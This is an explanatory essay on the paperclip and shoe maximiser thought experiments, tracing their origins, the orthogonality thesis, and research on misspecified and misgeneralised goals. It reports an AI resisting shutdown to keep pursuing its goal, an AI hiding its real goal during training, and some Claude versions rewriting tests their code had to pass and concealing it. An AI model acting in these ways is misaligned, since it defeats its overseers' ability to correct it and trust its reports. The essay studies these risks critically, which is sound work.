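# Single-Minded Optimisers: What the Paperclip and Shoe Thought Experiments Show About Misaligned AI

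## The thought experiment and where it came from

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It describes a machine far more capable than any human, whose only aim is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. The machine turns more and more of the world into paperclips and the factories that make them, and humanity dies out along the way. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at a small American research institute, both used the example in 2003. It has since become the usual illustration of how an AI could do enormous harm without being hostile.

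The argument would work equally well with any other trivial product in place of paperclips. A shoe maximiser is a very capable AI whose only final goal, the one thing it pursues for its own sake, is for as many shoes as possible to exist. It has the same structure as the paperclip maximiser but is a little easier to picture, since almost everyone owns shoes and knows what they are for.

### The example, step by step

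Suppose a shoe company builds an AI to run its production, and the system's only goal is for as many shoes as possible to exist. At first, it is about as capable as a competent manager. *Paperclip maximizer*, an early encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, describes how a paperclip maximiser at that level could pursue its goal in ordinary ways, by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them, or starting to make them. The shoe AI similarly negotiates for leather, speeds up the stitching lines and opens a second plant, and its owners are delighted.

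The system then works on improving its own design, because a cleverer AI would make more shoes, and each improvement helps it find the next. Writers on the subject call this runaway process an intelligence explosion, but the example doesn't require one. According to the same LessWrong entry, if a society has already handed most of its work to machines, the first AI with roughly general abilities might take control through some fairly narrow trick.

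As the system becomes more capable, it can acquire more resources, buying up rubber and cotton, then steel and electricity, then land. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) described a machine that transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip manufacturing facilities. An AI maximising the number of shoes it makes has good reason to build factories on that scale before it makes most of them.

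In the last step, the AI harms people, though it never sets out to. They need farmland and clean water, but by now the AI has other uses for both. If they try to shut it down, it resists, because stopping would mean fewer shoes.

### Goals, utility and superintelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For the shoe maximiser, leather, money, electricity and even its own intelligence are instrumental. For people, shoes themselves are instrumental because they keep feet dry.

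A paperclip maximiser does not share the human purpose of holding paper together, though it is easy to assume that it does. In February 2004 Keith Henson, a contributor to SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI that Yudkowsky had founded, suggested that a paperclip-making mind might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, start making report covers, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied by asking why any of this would matter "from the perspective of a mind that only wants paperclips". Similarly, the shoe maximiser would go on making shoes when there was no one left to wear them, and it has no reason to care whether they fit.

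Theorists state such a goal exactly with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work, Yudkowsky defines this number as the count of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If the agent made shoes instead, one shoe that lasted a thousand years would be worth as much as a thousand shoes that lasted a year each. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the shoes it has as well as to make more.

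A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose that all shoes last equally long and that the AI has two plans. The first is certain to yield a billion shoes. The second has a 1 per cent chance of yielding a trillion and will otherwise yield none. The second plan has the higher expected yield, at ten billion shoes (1 per cent of a trillion), so the maximiser chooses it, whereas the directors of a shoe company would take the certain billion.

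An agent can be a paperclip or shoe maximiser even if it is ignorant of a great deal or plainly mistaken. On Yudkowsky's definition, a paperclip maximiser need only always prefer, once it has worked out the consequences of two actions, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

The AI in the example is usually a superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. An ordinary shoe company does not qualify either. Its staff can together do things that no single person could, but on Bostrom's account a corporation is not integrated enough to count as one intellect, and in many fields it does much worse than an individual.

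The shoe maximiser has a misaligned goal, meaning one that its makers did not intend or that people would not endorse. It is also a single-minded optimiser, an imagined agent that has one goal and pursues it consistently and without limit. This single-mindedness is an assumption of the example, and the most common objection is that no realistic AI would be so single-minded.

### Indifference and malice

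The shoe maximiser has neither the hatred nor the wish to rule that films tend to give dangerous machines. Yudkowsky made this point in a sentence that LessWrong's early entry uses as its epigraph, which says that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but can use your atoms for something else.

Malice and indifference differ in the weight, w, that an agent gives to human welfare. If S is the number of shoes in an outcome and H is human welfare, the agent's utility is S + wH. A benevolent agent has a positive w. A malicious agent has a negative w, so it counts human suffering as a gain and will give up some shoes to cause it. An indifferent agent has a w of exactly zero. Suppose one plan yields a million shoes and leaves a town standing, while another yields a million and one and destroys the town. The indifferent agent destroys the town for one extra shoe. It would spare the town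 just as readily if sparing it yielded the extra shoe.

It may be a mistake to expect malice from a machine. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), Bostrom says an AI would be stranger than a green, scaly alien. The alien would have evolved, so it would probably have motives to do with food, injury, predators or offspring, and if it came from a social species it might resent free riders or worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things. Spite and the love of power plausibly evolved too, so a machine without ordinary human kindness may well lack human cruelty as well.

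LessWrong's entry concludes that an AI which nobody has specifically programmed to be benevolent would be "almost as dangerous" as one designed to be malevolent. This does not follow from the definition of indifference. A malicious AI would seek people out wherever they were, while an indifferent one would harm them only where harming them, or taking what they need, yields more shoes. The two are about equally dangerous only if that is true of nearly everyone.

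### Why the product is trivial

LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a later version of the encyclopedia entry, explains that paperclips were originally chosen because nobody is likely to build an AI with that goal, and because the goal has little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If an AI built to win wars caused a disaster, a reader could blame the violence already in the goal. Making shoes also seems harmless, so if that goal leads to disaster, the cause has to be the way the AI pursues it and everything the goal leaves out.

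Anyone can count shoes, so there is no reason to suspect that the AI has misunderstood its goal, as there might be with a less tangible one. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was arguing with Yudkowsky over a proposal to have AIs value human happiness as they had learned to recognise it in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy the goal, a remark Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. One could answer that such a machine has misunderstood happiness and that a cleverer one would get it right, but this answer doesn't work for the shoe maximiser, because it already understands correctly what shoes are.

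A count of shoes also leaves out human welfare. Real shoe production serves people, but the count is the same whether or not anyone wears the shoes.

The trivial product makes the example sound silly. LessWrong's entry says that the AI's behaviour may look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. It adds that the behaviour would be stupid for a human being, who also wants life, love and variety, but that the AI's goal includes none of these. The product stands for any goal that people would consider almost worthless, and those who use the example do not offer it as a forecast about paperclips or shoes.

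Other versions give the AI a different goal. Some people tell the story with postage stamps, which changes only the object. A version about proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, makes a bigger difference. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a sceptic who raises the case of an AI asked to settle the conjecture. The AI converts the whole Solar System into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. A proof, unlike a shoe, is not made of anything, and the task has a natural end. If the AI still consumes the Solar System, it must need the matter as a means of reaching its goal.

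The cancer version replaces the worthless goal with one that nearly everybody shares. According to LessWrong's entry, an AI that instantly vaporised all human beings would have eliminated cancer. The deaths are no longer a side effect but the means of reaching the goal. This version mainly illustrates the difference between the wording of a request and what the person making it wants. The shoe example doesn't depend on that difference, because it works even if the AI's goal came from no request at all.

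LessWrong also describes a version in which the AI maximises smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and rearranges every human face to produce them. In this version, the goal began as a measure of something good, but the AI keeps pursuing it after smiles no longer indicate happiness.

### Who thought of it

The general pattern predates the paperclip thought experiment. Yudkowsky introduced his Riemann scenario in June 2001 to challenge it. He argued that its emotional force depends on everyone listening already knowing that the outcome is unfriendly. If people could build an AI that fully understood how they make that judgement, the scenario might lose that force.

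The earliest known public use of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology argued about the future. He wrote that the AIs he had been describing would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not explain them. He also called these AIs "hostile", which does not fit well with the lesson about indifference.

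Bostrom presented his paper at a conference on systems research and cybernetics held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The paperclip example appears in it twice, for different purposes. Early on, Bostrom warns against assuming that artificial minds would have human motives. He notes that humans are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no desire to revolt. It could also have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. This claim is only that such a mind is possible, and it doesn't establish how likely one is or how anyone would come to build it.

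Bostrom returns to the paperclips near the end, where he lists ways that creating a superintelligence could go wrong. Its creators might build it to serve only themselves. Or a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals and produce a machine whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. A subtler mistake could lead to a world that people would now judge desirable but that turns out to lack something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom still concludes that the overall risk is probably lowest if superintelligence is developed as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology in warfare.

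It is unclear whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom thought of the example first. Yudkowsky's message came four and a half months before the conference, but Bostrom must have written his paper some time before he presented it, possibly before March. They knew each other's work. Bostrom cites two pieces by Yudkowsky, including *Creating Friendly AI*, but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky has claimed the idea as his own and believes he set it out more fully in an even earlier message. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find that message, but it seems nobody has. One AI-assisted search of the Extropians and SL4 archives found nothing before March 2003. This is weak evidence that no earlier message exists, because the search also missed Yudkowsky's February 2004 exchange with Henson and dated the first SL4 discussion of paperclips to June 2004.

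Later attributions do little to settle who came up with the thought experiment. The edit history of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* shows that the entry first credited Bostrom, then conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and then Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. Other sources usually credit Bostrom. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter about him, does so too, but describes an AI whose task is to improve the output of a paperclip factory. The 2003 paper describes only a machine with paperclips as its top goal. Adding the factory task turns the example into a story about a careless instruction, and Yudkowsky has since said that he meant something else. On present evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to mention the idea publicly, though Bostrom was the first to publish an argument using it.

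### The premises

The shoe maximiser is an imagined case, so the fact that no such machine exists doesn't refute it. It is relevant to real AI only if three further claims are true.

1. **Such a goal could arise.** An AI could come to have a final goal that people would consider worthless, although nobody wanted it to. Bostrom's remark about arbitrary goals makes such a mind conceivable, and his programmers' mistake is one way of getting there. Neither shows that the thing is likely.

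2. **Intelligence would not correct it.** As the AI became more capable it would keep the goal and pursue it more effectively. This is less obvious than it may sound, since Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, and he allows that a superintelligence could surpass human beings in moral thinking. The example requires that an AI could understand perfectly well why shoes matter so little to people and go on wanting nothing else.

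3. **Pursuing it would harm people.** The AI would have to be powerful enough to get its way when people resisted, and people, or the things they need to live, would have to stand between it and more shoes. If it could make nearly as many shoes while leaving them alone, an indifferent AI would still need some reason to forgo the difference.

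## How an AI could come to have a worthless goal

A shoe company wants profits and its customers want dry feet, but nobody wants the planet covered in shoes. The first premise therefore needs to explain how an AI could end up with that goal. Writers on the subject suggest that the designers could state the wrong goal, a firm could deliberately give its AI a narrow commercial aim, or training an AI to do one thing could produce an agent that wants something else. Yudkowsky says he meant the third possibility by the paperclips.

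### Stating the wrong goal

The programmers' mistake that Bostrom described would give the AI a misspecified goal, which is a misaligned goal caused by a wrong instruction or reward. Researchers also call this a failure of outer alignment. Programmers might well choose a goal that is easy to count and usually goes along with what they want, though they are unlikely to write "shoes" when they mean "human welfare".

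Suppose some programmers want an AI to make people happy. Happiness is hard to measure, but a camera can count smiles, so they tell the AI to maximise smiles. Every option they think of, such as telling better jokes or curing diseases, would make people happier and also make them smile more, so the goal looks safe to them. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky describes an option they have missed, which is to turn all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. The figures below are invented to illustrate the problem.

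| What the AI could do | Smiles at any moment | Human happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell better jokes | 1 billion | A little higher |
| Cure common diseases | 2 billion | Much higher |
| Fix every human face in a grin | 8 billion | Very low |
| Turn the Earth into molecular smiley faces | More than 10⁴⁰ | None |

U is the number of smiles and V is the amount of happiness. The programmers compared only the first two options. The one with the higher U also has the higher V, so they concluded that an AI maximising U would do good. But of all the options available to the AI, the one in the last row has the highest U, and its V is zero.

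Smiles track happiness in ordinary life because happiness usually causes them. Once an AI can produce smiles in some other way, that link no longer holds. An AI scored on smiles would probably score highest by producing them without people, because people need food and sleep, take about twenty years to grow up, and stop smiling when they are tired. Without people, all those resources can go into producing smiles.

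Testing might not reveal the problem. While the AI is weak, jokes may be the best it can do, so it will seem to be working as intended. The other options become available only when it is more capable. Forbidding molecular faces wouldn't help much. Yudkowsky points out that the next-best option will often be something similar that the rule doesn't cover, such as slightly different faces.

Experts can make this sort of mistake too. At a conference in 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI would be to keep getting better at compressing the data from its senses. He expected this to motivate science and art, because a scientific law summarises many observations briefly. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI could do better by building devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. Data that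 had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing, and the AI would score highly without doing any science.

Nobody has built Schmidhuber's AI, but misspecified rewards have already produced odd behaviour on a small scale. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for having as few visibly unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head.

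Thorstad also quotes a much more alarming case that the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined in 2019. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Unlike the AI that eliminates cancer by vaporising everyone, this one is looking for a cure. The stated goal is worthwhile, and the harm comes from what people left out of the request.

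### Choosing a narrow goal on purpose

An AI's makers can give it a misaligned goal deliberately. Suppose the directors of the shoe company tell their AI to sell as many pairs as possible because that is what they want. The AI does so, even when this means taking farmland and water from everybody else. Most people wouldn't endorse that goal.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a BuzzFeed essay from December 2017, that the story describes companies better than machines. He starts from Elon Musk's version, in which an AI given the task of picking strawberries covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. According to Chiang, this AI "does what every tech startup wishes it could do": it grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly. It also lacks what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask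 whether what it is doing is a good idea. People who run companies have that ability, but he argues that the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that technologists have created "a devil in their own image", and that their fears, though probably sincere, don't show that the threat is real.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) had already made the comparison with companies, describing corporations as artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. He too thought the risk of robots taking over was very small.

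Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, answered Chiang on his blog Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble the imagined AIs, since both pursue a target while ignoring most of what people value, but he didn't think the resemblance was a reason to doubt the danger from AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argued, and nobody takes that as evidence that fusion power is impossible. He also pointed out that the worry began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky before people in Silicon Valley took it up, so it can't simply be a projection of how technology executives behave.

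Alexander's reply counters Chiang's conclusion about AI, but not his complaint about companies. If anything, the likeness between companies and AI supports the first premise. In Alexander's example, Facebook in a sense "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because it consists of people who know it, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

Real companies may be less single-minded than Chiang suggests. He claims that Facebook's goal is to show people advertisements. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), written by an economist, responds that Facebook offers no paid version without advertisements because it expects to earn more from them than users would pay. On this account, advertisements are only a means to profit, and the threat of antitrust action also restrains the company. Companies also differ from the imagined AI in ability.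 Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that they outdo individuals on tasks that can be split among many people, but perform at roughly human level or below on other tasks.

It is also possible that nobody would need to choose the worthless goal. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines superintelligent AIs whose goals match the needs of competing firms perfectly. Firms grow by reinvesting the earnings they retain, and retained earnings are roughly

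retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes.

The firms that grow fastest are therefore the ones that pay their workers and owners least, and over time they displace the others. Wages fall to the minimum people need to survive and work, or to zero if machines are cheaper. Payments to owners may also fall to zero. With hardly any customers left, firms produce mainly for one another's investment, which Pueyo says "would serve no purpose". The scenario assumes almost no political limits on markets and almost no technological limits on production. Both are large assumptions, and governments could prevent the first from coming true.

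### Training for one thing and getting another

Both of these explanations assume that an AI ends up with the goal its makers give it, but modern training is less direct. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, a reward signal scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward rules out goals that lead to low-scoring behaviour during training, but if two goals lead to behaviour that scores equally well during training, the system may acquire either one.

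A misgeneralised goal is a misaligned goal that an AI learns in training even though the instruction or reward was acceptable. Researchers also call this a failure of inner alignment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced several examples with simple computer games. In one, an agent moves around a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and opening a chest uses up one key. It gets a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

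During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent whose goal was to collect keys would do about as well as one whose goal was to open chests. The researchers then put the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it was distracted by the pictures of the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those.

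The reward was correct throughout. Keys were only a means of opening chests, but the agent acted as if collecting them were a final goal. Unlike an AI that exploits a misspecified reward, which scores highly while doing something nobody wanted, this agent scored badly on its reward because it was pursuing something else.

The agent was also still good at the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) sets out three conditions that distinguish cases like this from ordinary incompetence. The system behaves well in training but badly in the new setting, it visibly keeps its skills, and its new behaviour is close to optimal for some other non-trivial task. An agent that just bumped into walls would not meet the last two conditions.

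Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests, so keys gave a more frequent signal. Training on different mazes could have corrected this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if the true goal and the substitute require different behaviour. Most levels with ten keys and three chests distinguish between the two goals, but most with three keys and ten chests hardly do. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent was supposed to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go to that end instead. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

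This remedy is encouraging because it takes little effort, but the researchers already knew which two goals they needed to tell apart. The developers of an AI meant for every kind of work would have to anticipate the substitute goals it might learn, and find situations that expose them before the AI encounters those situations in use.

More recent experiments suggest that such goals can produce consistent choices and can outlast later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then had every agent choose between objects in 276 different pairings. Although training had never rewarded consistent choices between new objects, a single list of scores for each agent correctly predicted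 which object it would pick more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. If larger systems behave in the same way, training a system on the right goal may not remove a wrong one it learned earlier.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect training to usually miss its target. They summarise their argument in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page on the book's website about the AI in its fictional scenario. They argue that AIs increasingly pursue ends of their own as they become more intelligent, and that these ends will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended. They think these small differences will be enough for the AI to prefer a world without people, if it can get one.

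Their main support for the second step is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want food, sex and company, and now they use contraception. Soares gave another example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sweet and fatty foods once led people to eat healthily, but it leads to a very different diet now that they can make Oreos and Doritos. The mismatch was small in the environment that shaped the taste and became large when technology provided new options. Similarly, the smile-maximising AI seems to work well while it can only tell jokes.

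The analogy makes it plausible that training will produce goals that differ from the intended ones, but it gives less support to the idea that those goals will be worthless. People who eat too many biscuits still care about many other things. Developers can also test an AI in new situations and train it again, whereas natural selection included no test of how people would behave in a supermarket. Thorstad points out that an AI which valued green tea-drinking slightly too much would be misaligned but would pose little threat. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares largely about what happens as systems become more capable. They expect small differences in goals to lead to large differences in outcomes, while he expects broader training to make serious errors less likely.

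### From paperclips to squiggles

LessWrong renamed its "Paperclip maximizer" entry "Squiggle Maximizer" because of this explanation. According to a historical note in the entry, many people took the story to be about an AI told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people give an AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. In his account, the "paperclips" were tiny molecular shapes that happened to resemble paperclips. It isn't clear from his brief 2003 message whether he meant this at the time.

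The shapes are tiny because smaller objects earn a higher score from the same amount of material. If each object of the right kind adds one point, an AI with a mass M of material can score M/m points by making objects of mass m. A kilogram of material makes roughly one pair of shoes, but a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, enough for 5 × 10²² shapes of a thousand atoms each. An AI that learned a loose enough idea of a shoe might therefore fill the world with specks that no one would recognise as footwear. The argument doesn't depend on the objects being small, and would apply equally to giant mechanical clocks if people saw no value in them.

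Some of the site's users objected to the new name. One complaint was that the two names refer to different ideas, because an AI that makes ordinary paperclips on somebody's instructions is not a squiggle maximiser. On this view, what Yudkowsky originally meant doesn't determine what the old name means now. Another complaint was that the paperclip story is a teaching device that nobody takes literally, whereas the squiggles are closer to a prediction, which would need an argument that molecular shapes are more likely than anything else. The entry also doesn't fit its new name very well, since it still includes the smile and cancer versions, in which the goal is wrong from the start.

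The choice of name matters because the two stories require different precautions. If the danger is a badly worded goal, developers can work on the wording, but if the danger comes from training, an AI could end up with a worthless goal even with perfect wording.

In July 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to supply the missing argument in an essay, *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment*, which LessWrong lists under its squiggle entry. He presented the three-step argument as his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's reasoning and said he wasn't necessarily endorsing it.

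1. **Intelligence involves compression.** An intelligent agent finds patterns, and a pattern lets it store a lot of information briefly. A scientific law, for example, replaces a long table of observations. As agents become more intelligent, their representations should therefore become more compressed.

2. **The simplest goals resemble squiggle-making.** A simple goal can be scored by adding up many small parts, with no need to consider how the parts affect one another. It also applies everywhere. "As many shoes as possible" is simpler than "as many shoes as possible in this room", because the second goal requires a definition of a room. It is far simpler than "enough comfortable shoes for everyone who wants them".

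3. **Goals will therefore drift towards that form.** Training ought to prevent this, since an AI that started making squiggles would lose reward. But an AI that knows it is in training might behave well for the time being, so that people trust it and it can pursue its real goal later. Its behaviour would then hardly depend on what the goal was, and pressure towards simplicity could strip the goal down without anyone noticing a change.

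Ngo compares the result to a strict form of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare. Some utilitarians count only pleasure, whether or not humans feel it, and talk of filling the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces it most efficiently. If they are right that only pleasure matters, this would be wonderful, but to most other people it seems much like filling the universe with squiggles.

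The argument is weakest in moving from the first step to the third. An agent can compress what it knows about the world without simplifying what it wants. A physicist who learns a more elegant theory, for example, doesn't usually start wanting fewer things. Ngo acknowledges that he skips the question of which representations get compressed. The third step also requires an AI that is already hiding a misaligned goal, so the argument explains how a wrong goal might become worthless but not where it came from. Ngo calls arguments about the simplicity of goals vague and speculative, and this one shows only that squiggles are possible.

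### Whether the AI would know what people meant

A common objection is that a superintelligence would understand what people meant. If the directors of a shoe company ask for as many shoes as possible, any competent employee knows they don't want the oceans filled with trainers. An AI clever enough to defeat humanity would surely know this too.

The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* begins with a computer from decades ago with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". If an instruction produced an error, the user could type DWIM, and the machine would try to work out what the user had intended. It succeeded surprisingly often. This required both some ability to guess the user's intention and a program that acted on the guess. A superintelligence would certainly have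 the ability, but the objection also depends on the assumption that it would act on its guess.

A shoe maximiser could explain very well why its owners would be horrified by its goal, and might even use that understanding to predict when they would try to switch it off. Similarly, biologists who know what natural selection shaped their desires to achieve still use contraception. Whether great intelligence would eventually correct such a goal depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

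Designers could try to solve the problem by giving the AI the goal of doing what people mean. The AI would then use its understanding of what people mean to help them. But the designers would still have to instil that goal, and training might produce a different one, such as doing whatever gets approval.

Older versions of the reply also assumed that designers would have to set the goal while the AI was too simple to understand it, and that understanding would come too late. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead learn a great deal about what people mean first, from huge amounts of text, and companies then train them to be helpful assistants. Such a model interprets instructions using its knowledge of what people usually want, which makes a simple failure of wording much less likely.

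Thorstad tested this with Russell's cancer example. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives efficiently, "not to create unnecessary harm". He also asked about playing a game by collecting keys without opening chests, and it called that strategy inefficient because only opened chests earned points.

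These answers are strong evidence against the idea that an advanced AI would take every request literally because it can't understand what the request leaves unsaid. GPT-4o filled in the missing conditions without help. The answers are much weaker evidence of what an AI with a worthless goal would do. GPT-4o was only imagining that its sole aim was to cure cancer, and its refusal reflects the goals and habits it actually acquired in training. Thorstad also named the harmful plan himself and asked GPT-4o for its opinion. An AI in Russell's story would have to notice the harm in its own plan, while having the means and a strong reason to carry it out.

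We would expect many AIs with bad goals to refuse too. Suppose that an AI that cares about people would refuse 99 times in 100, and one that only wants approval for its answers would refuse 98 times in 100. One refusal then multiplies the odds that the AI cares about people by 99/98, an increase of about 1 per cent. Telling the two AIs apart requires situations in which they would behave differently, just as the keys-and-chests agent had to be tested in mazes with too many keys.

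What current models say can differ from what they do. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When asked in the abstract, Claude says that cheating is wrong, but some versions have cheated on programming tasks by rewriting the tests their code was supposed to pass, then tried to hide it. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure why, but they guess that training on code that passes tests left Claude with a preference for passing them. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of such a model's "preferences", because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. Their example is therefore evidence that training doesn't reliably instil the intended goal. A model that inconsistent is very different from a shoe maximiser, and studies of whether models seek reward for its own sake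 are more relevant to that comparison.

Thorstad claims more broadly that misgeneralisation becomes less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He notes that many of the known examples come from very simple systems. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) have since produced misgeneralisation in a small language model. They taught it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time.

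The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only questions with the label A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but on questions with the label B it fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, but training had selected the character that did well on A, and that character refused to answer B. The same pattern appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A language model can therefore keep improving in training and still fail completely outside it, even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. However, Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters in deliberately and don't expect failures that arise naturally to look much like this one.

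## Whether intelligence would correct a worthless goal

The thought experiment's second premise is that greater intelligence need not make an AI more moral, and the main support for this premise is the orthogonality thesis. If training has left an AI wanting only shoes, it may learn why people would think this goal absurd as it becomes more intelligent, but it need not come to agree with them. Still, it seems natural to expect that it eventually would. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett) describes an unspoken assumption that AI becomes more moral as its performance improves.

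### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, each point represents a combination of the two. The thesis is that a mind with almost any of these combinations could exist in principle, including a brilliant mind that wants only shoes. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

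There are a few exceptions, but wanting shoes isn't one of them. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that strongly wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay clever for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, grants that the thesis "taken literally, is false" for reasons like these. He also excludes any goal so complicated that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what the goal was.

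People use the orthogonality thesis to support three claims of different strengths: that a superintelligent shoe maximiser is possible, that people could build one in practice, and that they are likely to. Bostrom's thesis covers only the first, and he notes that it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. The thought experiment also directly supports only the first claim, because it describes a mind in which most readers can find no contradiction. This doesn't prove that such a mind is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone might yet discover a law connecting intelligence with motivation.

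Armstrong argues that people could build such minds if they could build human-level AI at all. Some designs keep the utility function separate from the planning, so engineers could give the AI any goal they liked. With other designs, they could at least copy the range of human goals, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. He also points out that anyone who denies that an efficient agent with a particular goal could exist must believe that a highly motivated society would fail to design one even with a million years and vast resources. That is hard to believe when the goal is making shoes. Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments make the claim about AIs we could build more probable but don't prove it.

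*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the possibility of a highly intelligent AI with a worthless goal has almost no bearing on whether anyone is likely to build one. For example, software engineers overwhelmingly want to avoid wiping out the world, and this might matter more than the range of minds that could exist. The essay attributes some of the confusion between possibility and likelihood to the word "orthogonal", which many readers take to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people said the orthogonality thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about mere possibility.

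Defenders of the thesis often make the distinction themselves. *AGI Ruin*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, lists orthogonality and the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals as separate sources of danger. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also takes the thesis to mean only that great capability doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

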